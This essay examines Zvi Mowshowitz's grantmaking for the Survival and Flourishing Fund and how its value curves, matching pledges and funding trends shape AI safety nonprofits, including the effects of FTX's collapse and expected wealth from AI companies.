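When Mowshowitz returned as a recommender in 2024, many applications looked as if someone had followed his list. They asked for a lot of money, often far more than the organization had ever spent. They told clear stories that connected the applicants to credible people and avoided visible risk. He joked that these were the consequences of his own actions, but did not regret publishing the advice.

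His influence is hard to separate from the growth of the field. Nearly every applicant wanted to expand, and an organization that plans to double its staff will ask for more money whether or not it has read his advice. The trend also continued without new advice of this kind. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, an annual list of charities for donors to consider, Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that the trend had only accelerated and that everyone seemed eager to double their headcount.

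In 2024 he went through the applications once just to adjust for the size of requests. He asked whether each request was reasonable for that organization, how long the money was meant to last, and whether it would cover all or part of the budget. He marked down plans to grow faster than is usually wise and tried to reward modest requests.

The new curves, made of straight segments, made this much easier because recommenders could place a high value on an applicant's first $100,000 and little or none on anything above that. Suppose a recommender values each dollar to a charity at 10 up to $100,000 and at 1 after that, and stops funding when the next dollar is worth less than 5. The charity gets $100,000 whether it asked for $100,000 or $500,000. If the value instead fell in a straight line from 10 at the first dollar to zero at the amount requested, the charity would get $50,000 for the smaller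 request and $250,000 for the larger.

The new format helps only recommenders who decide for themselves where to put the drop. A recommender who is short of time may still put it wherever the applicant suggests. Mowshowitz guesses that asking for somewhat more still helps applicants on average, though less than before, and reports that it definitely backfired with at least one recommender. Both can be true because funding depends on champions. If one of twelve recommenders marks down a greedy request, the applicant mainly loses that person's money, and the other eleven can still take the request at face value.

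Several good organizations wanted more than his whole budget, and some wanted a large share of the whole round. He asked which applicants other funders would find hard to understand, and assigned higher values to grants for those. He assigned lower values to large grants for organizations that could make a strong case elsewhere, but still wanted to give them small sums as an endorsement. His best example was METR, which tests what the most advanced AI models can do. Funders well outside the field already admired it, and its budget was rapidly outgrowing SFF's. Another example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned of extinction from AI. Its needs exceeded his budget, and by then donors could easily understand its cause.

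So the legibility that helped an applicant in 2021 could cost it money from Mowshowitz three years later. He also gave low values to programs that recruit and train people, partly because he expected others to favor them. This reasoning depends on guessing correctly what other funders will do, and if they all reason the same way, a good applicant can end up without funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund still recommended $1.61 million for MIRI in 2025, nearly all from the Freedom Track, though not necessarily from Mowshowitz.

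### Advice to donors

Mowshowitz reverses the advice on legibility for donors. The best of the easily understood projects probably have funding already, so those still seeking it tend to be ones that others have passed over. A donor who personally knows of good work that large funders can't easily assess should be more eager to fund it, because the donor knows why nobody else has. Mowshowitz himself has high confidence in the Effective Institutions Project, which works on AI governance, partly because of successes he has agreed to keep confidential.

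He also warns donors against asking only what one more dollar would do. Suppose a charity has $100,000 and runs two programs that each cost that much, one excellent and one mediocre. If it funds the excellent one first, it has to ask donors to support the mediocre one. If it funds the mediocre one first, it can truthfully say that its best work will stop without their help. Donors who respond only to the second appeal reward charities for putting their best work at risk.

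He again gave training programs low priority in 2025, but noted a counterargument. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic might soon be able to sell shares and give away a lot of money, which would make a larger supply of people and projects more useful. Anthropic has since gone public, as *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) mentions, so the argument is now stronger.

### Matching pledges

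Since 2025, applicants have also been able to improve their chances with matching pledges. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* describes these as a funder's promise to match outside donations up to a fixed amount. The applicant picks a deadline and a matching rate between 0.25 and 4. At a rate of 0.25, the funder gives 25 cents for each outside dollar.

In 2025, 29 organizations had matching pledges totaling $8.83 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund explains that applicants who accepted some or all of their money as matching pledges were evaluated more favorably, because the algorithm considered what the required outside donations would achieve. An organization has to raise P/m to claim a whole pledge P at matching rate m.

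| Organization | Pledge | Rate | Outside donations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing Future Foundation | $270,000 | 3 | $90,000 |
| METR | $428,000 | 1 | $428,000 |
| MIRI | $1,392,000 | 1 | $1,392,000 |
| Effective Institutions Project | $358,000 | 0.25 | $1,432,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $696,000 | 0.25 | $2,784,000 |

A low rate requires the applicant to raise more outside money to collect the full pledge, so it should bring a larger boost, but it also increases the risk of falling short. Organizations that already have other donors can accept that risk most easily. They can also collect on donations they would have received anyway and still get the boost.

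The new feature caused a mistake much like the one with Topos. Mowshowitz wrote that, in hindsight, he gave the Effective Institutions Project less than he would have liked because of quirks in how matching worked and how he tried to adjust his curves for them. All but $20,000 of its $378,000 recommendation was a matching pledge.

### Conditions for applying in 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) takes applications all year, and the same form serves as a request for a speculation grant. SFF says most organizations receive a speculation grant within a month of approval, while a full round takes six to eight months. Applicants to a themed round fill in a supplementary form. Previous grantees have to apply again, and a university or other large organization can submit several applications if each has its own team, plan and budget.

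Before they apply, individuals must have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives the money on their behalf. In 2025, for example, Lightcone Infrastructure was the receiving charity for John Wentworth's research. Nonprofits need either charity status or a sponsor that has it, and can be in any country that the United States doesn't consider an adversary. Companies must already be incorporated and have a bank account. SFF funds them in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and sometimes elsewhere on stricter terms. By default, grantees have to release the resulting intellectual property under open licenses, with exceptions for work that openness would undermine, such as the design of tamper-evident parts.

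An applicant that recommenders like can benefit even after Tallinn's money runs out. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), SFF published recommendations beyond the amount he provided, so that other donors could act on them.

SFF has become stricter about deadlines. The 2026 main round closed on April 22 and the last themed round on July 8. Late applicants can still get a speculation grant but have to wait for the next round, as Topos would have had to do under these rules.

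## How the funding shapes organizations and the field

Mowshowitz wrote in 2021 that an organization that has argued for a large grant and received it comes under pressure to spend it. If the organization keeps some of the money, donors may stop giving and fall out of the habit. If it spends everything, it can point to its bigger operation when asking for a bigger grant, and its record of raising money helps it raise more. He compared this to how departments in companies and government agencies make sure to use up their budgets.

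Mowshowitz concluded that organizations take on extra tasks and expand beyond what they need or can do well. They have little reason to stay small, or to close once they have achieved their goals.

The value curves add to this pressure even when recommenders use them sensibly. Suppose a charity can use $200,000, its first dollar is worth 2, and a dollar in "hold" is worth 1. A recommender with plenty of money gives it $100,000. If the charity still has $60,000 from last year, it can use only $140,000 more, and the first of those dollars is worth 1.4. Its grant is then

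140,000 × (1 − 1/1.4) = $40,000

The charity has lost $60,000 of new money, exactly what it saved. For any savings R smaller than the original grant, the new grant is

G = L(1 − h/v₀) − R

where h is again the value of a dollar in "hold". Recommenders have good reason to give less to a group with money in the bank, but this means that saving earns the group nothing.

Savings protect a group whose grants may stop, and SFF's grants can change quickly. SFF recommended $979,000 for ALLFED in 2021, $113,000 in 2024 and $30,000 in 2025. Its recommendation for MIRI rose from $54,000 in 2024 to $1.61 million in 2025. A charity that hires people on the assumption that its last grant will continue may have to dismiss them a year later. The 2021 recommenders told a few grantees not to feel obliged to spend the money soon. Mowshowitz hoped this would have some effect, but still saw an ongoing problem.

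His claim that organizations outgrow their competence is harder to check. If a group doubles its staff in a year, at least half its people are new by the end of it, and someone has to train them while the existing work continues. But Mowshowitz argued mainly from incentives rather than from examples of groups that got worse as they grew. Nearly every applicant in 2024 wanted to expand, as he would have predicted, though rapid progress in AI had also given them more to do.

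### Too Much Money

Mowshowitz uses "Too Much Money" to mean having more to spend than one can see good uses for, and he thought the 2021 round had arguably reached that point. Any one recommender in control of the whole $9.6 million would have returned a substantial part of it. Together, the six spent nearly all of it, because each funded things that others would not have.

This can lower the standard for a grant. In an invented example, all six recommenders agree on $3 million of projects, and each also has $1 million of personal favorites. Each would spend at most $4 million alone, but the panel can spend $9 million. Two-thirds of that goes to projects that five of the six consider worse than saving the money.

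Mowshowitz also believed that organizations applied too rarely, so part of the surplus may really have been a shortage of applications.

Much of the money came from cryptocurrency. Bitcoin reached a record of almost $69,000 in November 2021, and early holders who worried about AI became rich much faster than anyone could found and staff good organizations. Mowshowitz thought easy money encouraged people to design their work to attract grants.

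The AI safety papers that restate one prisoner's dilemma are an example. Suppose two companies each earn 3 if both are careful and 2 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it earns 4 and the careful one earns 1. Each company earns more by cutting corners, whatever the other does. A regulator could change that by fining companies 2 for cutting corners, because being careful would then earn more in every case. A paper that describes the problem doesn't change the payoffs, so it can help only by persuading someone with that kind of power. A tenth paper on the same dilemma is useful only if the first nine didn't reach or didn't persuade that person.

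Mowshowitz was similarly critical of field-building, which means recruiting and training people to work on AI safety. He thought it added people with AI safety job titles without necessarily making AI safer. SFF's panels have continued to fund such programs. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, received recommendations of $639,000 in 2024 and $289,000 in 2025, none of it from Mowshowitz's Freedom Track. But in 2025 the Freedom Track recommended $1 million for PIBBSS, which runs research fellowships. That recommendation may have come from the track's other two recommenders.

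He also strongly dislikes regranting, in which a funder gives money to a fund that passes it on. He worried about self-dealing and double-counting. If SFF gives $100,000 to a fund and the fund gives it to a researcher, both can report $100,000 of grants, although the researcher receives the money only once. He feared the whole thing could become "a giant circle of nothing" if the funds then spend the money on expanding their own movement.

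But Mowshowitz wasn't sure about this criticism, because regranters fund many individuals, and he thinks funding individuals, if done well, is far better than funding organizations. He counted the Long-Term Future Fund's support for John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, as a clear success. The larger Survival and Flourishing Fund later supported Wentworth too, recommending $258,000 for his research in 2025.

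Regranters have since received a smaller share of SFF's money. In 2024 the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, Longview Philanthropy and Manifund, which all distribute other people's money or advise on it, together received $1.14 million, or 6 percent of the total. The two EA funds received more than a fifth in 2021. All of the 2024 money for these three organizations came from Main Track recommendations. None of them appeared on the 2025 list. SFF now gets much of the benefit of regranting from its speculators.

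Mowshowitz thought nearly all small grants made without an application were good individually, but that such grants distort a community's culture once people start seeking them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has moved further toward grants without applications, and says it set up an Initiative Committee in 2024 to make them. Lightcone Commons also lets its evaluators recommend any organization in the world, whether or not it has applied.

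### Seeking money and influence

Mowshowitz's harshest criticism was of the two rejected plans to raise money from founders and heirs. He couldn't understand why anyone would prioritize this when donors already had billions available. He expected the fundraisers to become something like court advisers, with little control over their patrons even if they were sincere. He thought most of the money would go to causes that don't matter, and most of the rest to projects that only appeared to serve good causes.

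Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a nonprofit that SFF has also funded, argued in the comments that more money would still be valuable. Whether he is right depends partly on how well fundraisers can steer the money they raise. If $1 spent on fundraising brings in $10 and only 10 percent reaches projects as good as those SFF would have funded, the fundraising breaks even. At 50 percent, it returns five times its cost. Timing also matters, and on that point events have supported Gooen. A founder's pledge can take years to pay out, so one made in 2021 might have paid out in 2024, when SFF had far more good applicants than it could afford to fund.

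Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to the strength of Mowshowitz's language. The criticism is fair where Mowshowitz wrote about motives. He called the two plans "pyramid schemes" and said he expected the people behind them to be seeking money and power largely for themselves, but he gave no evidence about those people. His argument doesn't depend on their motives, since even a well-meaning fundraiser has reason to please a rich patron.

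Mowshowitz is generally deeply skeptical whenever the best way to do good seems to be giving "people like me" more money or power, and only somewhat less skeptical of plans to create more such people. The commenter Mau replied that seeking influence is harmful mainly when it dominates a community, but Mowshowitz answered that the damage starts well before that.

A simple model supports Mowshowitz if nothing holds the influence-seekers back. Suppose they make up 10 percent of a community, and each funding round doubles their numbers relative to everyone else's. After four rounds they make up 64 percent. Their share can stay near 10 percent only if funders also reward other kinds of work, and Mowshowitz thought funders were already treating influence as an achievement in itself. SFF has continued to fund influence. Alpenglow, his best example of useful access to powerful people, became the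 Centre for Long-Term Resilience, for which SFF recommended $1.08 million in 2024 and $565,000 in 2025.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, asked whether Lightcone was also a case of "people like me". In 2021 Lightcone was offering people who worked on AI safety an office with free food and staff to run their errands. Mowshowitz found the offer compelling. He had seen projects fail over small expenses and lost time, and said such help would make his own work much easier. He would happily have funded Lightcone if the panel had not recused him.

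Any reply Mowshowitz made to Shah is hard to find, but his post had already conceded much of the point. He described the plan as making life better for a class of people he at least partly belongs to, and said this was a reason he shouldn't decide on its funding. By his own rule, he should have been skeptical of Lightcone, because someone has to choose who gets a desk, and that is a form of power, like the power over other people's money that the fundraisers sought. He could have argued that Lightcone was different because it helped people who were already doing useful work, but it would still have involved that power.

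Lightcone closed the Berkeley office in March 2023, partly because its leaders had come to doubt that helping the whole community work faster was good for the world. The closure shows that grantees can shut down something they run, although Lightcone itself continued and now runs an events campus. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.31 million for Lightcone in 2025, with only $26,000 from the Freedom Track. Lightcone Commons also takes 3 percent of the grants that pass through it, so Lightcone now has a financial interest in moving more money. It would earn $3 million if donors gave $100 million through the platform.

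Mowshowitz later sought grants himself. In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $33,000, all from the Freedom Track, for the Balsa Policy Institute, the nonprofit he founded. The conflict rule presumably kept him from funding it, so the recommendation would have come from his two colleagues on the track.

### After FTX

Much of the money that Mowshowitz considered excessive soon disappeared. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had become EA's most prominent new donor and one of its largest. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Mowshowitz was suspicious of people who seek money and power, but he had been optimistic about Bankman-Fried in the comments on his 2021 post.

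The collapse weakened Mowshowitz's case against fundraising, since some of the billions he thought were available turned out not to exist, but it strengthened his advice to keep grants in reserve. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcements show that its own giving did not fall.

| Round | Advance estimate | Total distributed or expected |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, first half | $9–10 million | $9.8 million |
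| 2021, second half | $8–12 million | $9.6 million |
| 2022, first half | $5–10 million | $8.1 million |
| 2022, second half | $8 million | $10 million |
| 2023, first half | $10 million | $21 million |
| 2023, second half | $9–21 million | $21.3 million |
| 2024 | $5–15 million | $19.9 million |
| 2025 | $10–20 million | $34.9 million |

The total for the second half of 2023 includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate program. Every round since late 2022 has ended above its estimate, but in 2021 the panel had trouble finding enough to fund.

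In 2024 Mowshowitz found "an embarrassment of riches" among the applicants. That round had about twice as much money as his first one, but its 80 listed recommendations averaged $238,000, compared with $565,000 in 2021. He noted that other major funders were withdrawing from entire areas, and he tried to worry less than his colleagues about whether SFF was paying more than its fair share.

Recommendations rose from $19.01 million in 2024 to $34.33 million in 2025. $9.7 million of the 2025 sum depended on grantees raising matching donations, so the unconditional amount grew by about 30 percent.

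In 2021 Mowshowitz was comfortable waiting for better opportunities, but by 2024 he thought that AGI could arrive "scarily soon" and that donors should spend much more aggressively. That change alone can turn a surplus of funding into a shortage. If the value of a saved dollar falls from 1 to 0.5, a charity that can use $200,000 and has a first-dollar value of 2 gets $150,000 instead of $100,000, and one with a first-dollar value of 0.9 gets $89,000 instead of nothing. The scarcity he reported reflects a change in his outlook as well as better applicants.

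He also worried that nonprofit salaries were too low, while other recommenders worried that they were too high. People who work on AI safety can often earn far more at AI companies. Mowshowitz mentioned Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI who lived so cheaply that it hurt his productivity until a podcast interview brought him support. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which is part of SFF's circle and develops the S-process software, pays market rates for programmers. In 2024 it advertised a job at $250,000 to $350,000 a year. The average recommendation for an entire organization that year was less than $250,000.

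Better pay can be compatible with Mowshowitz's warning about growth. A group with $1 million can employ five people at $200,000 or ten at $100,000, and five people are easier to manage. But the group with ten looks more ambitious on a grant application.

Mowshowitz mentions retroactive funding as a proposed way to give outsized successes the reward they now lack. Suppose a project costs $100,000 and has a 5 percent chance of an enormous success. If funders reliably pay $3 million for such successes, the project earns $150,000 on average, so someone can afford to back it in advance. The group could also collect its reward without inventing plans to spend it. He reports that funders have shown little enthusiasm for doing this on the necessary scale. SFF's payments to speculators resemble this only loosely, because they reward whoever picked the grant, before anyone knows how the work turned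 out.

### New wealth from AI companies

As of December 2026, most of the money donors have promised has yet to arrive. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic's stock market debut in November valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, or $112 billion, which is more than 3,000 times what SFF recommended in grants in 2025.

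Much of this will go to causes other than AI safety. Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. If 1 percent of that went to AI safety, the field would get $370 million a year, more than ten times SFF's 2025 total. But many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and nobody knows which causes they will choose.

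Some AI safety groups already have large donors. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the nonprofit Redwood Research is funded by a $36 million grant, which is more than SFF recommended in all of 2025. Newer funders are also looking for applicants. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), Astralis Foundation offered around $10 million, about as much as SFF's whole 2021 round, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer.

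The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) estimated that it would distribute $20 million to $40 million across its 2026 rounds. It expected to announce the main recommendations in September and the rest by the end of November, but searches in early December turned up no results.

Nonprofits are already preparing to expand in the hope of gifts from AI companies' founders and employees, behavior Mowshowitz warned about in 2021. The new money also creates a conflict he did not face then, because some AI safety groups exist to test or criticize the companies whose shares would fund their work.

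The gifts could shrink as suddenly as the FTX money did. Chen asked people familiar with AI safety funding how likely leading AI companies were to lose, say, 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One reported Claude's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn's wealth also depends heavily on AI, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. A crash could therefore reduce SFF's budget just as its grantees lost their other donors. Someone suggested in reply that this might be fine, because funding would be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled.
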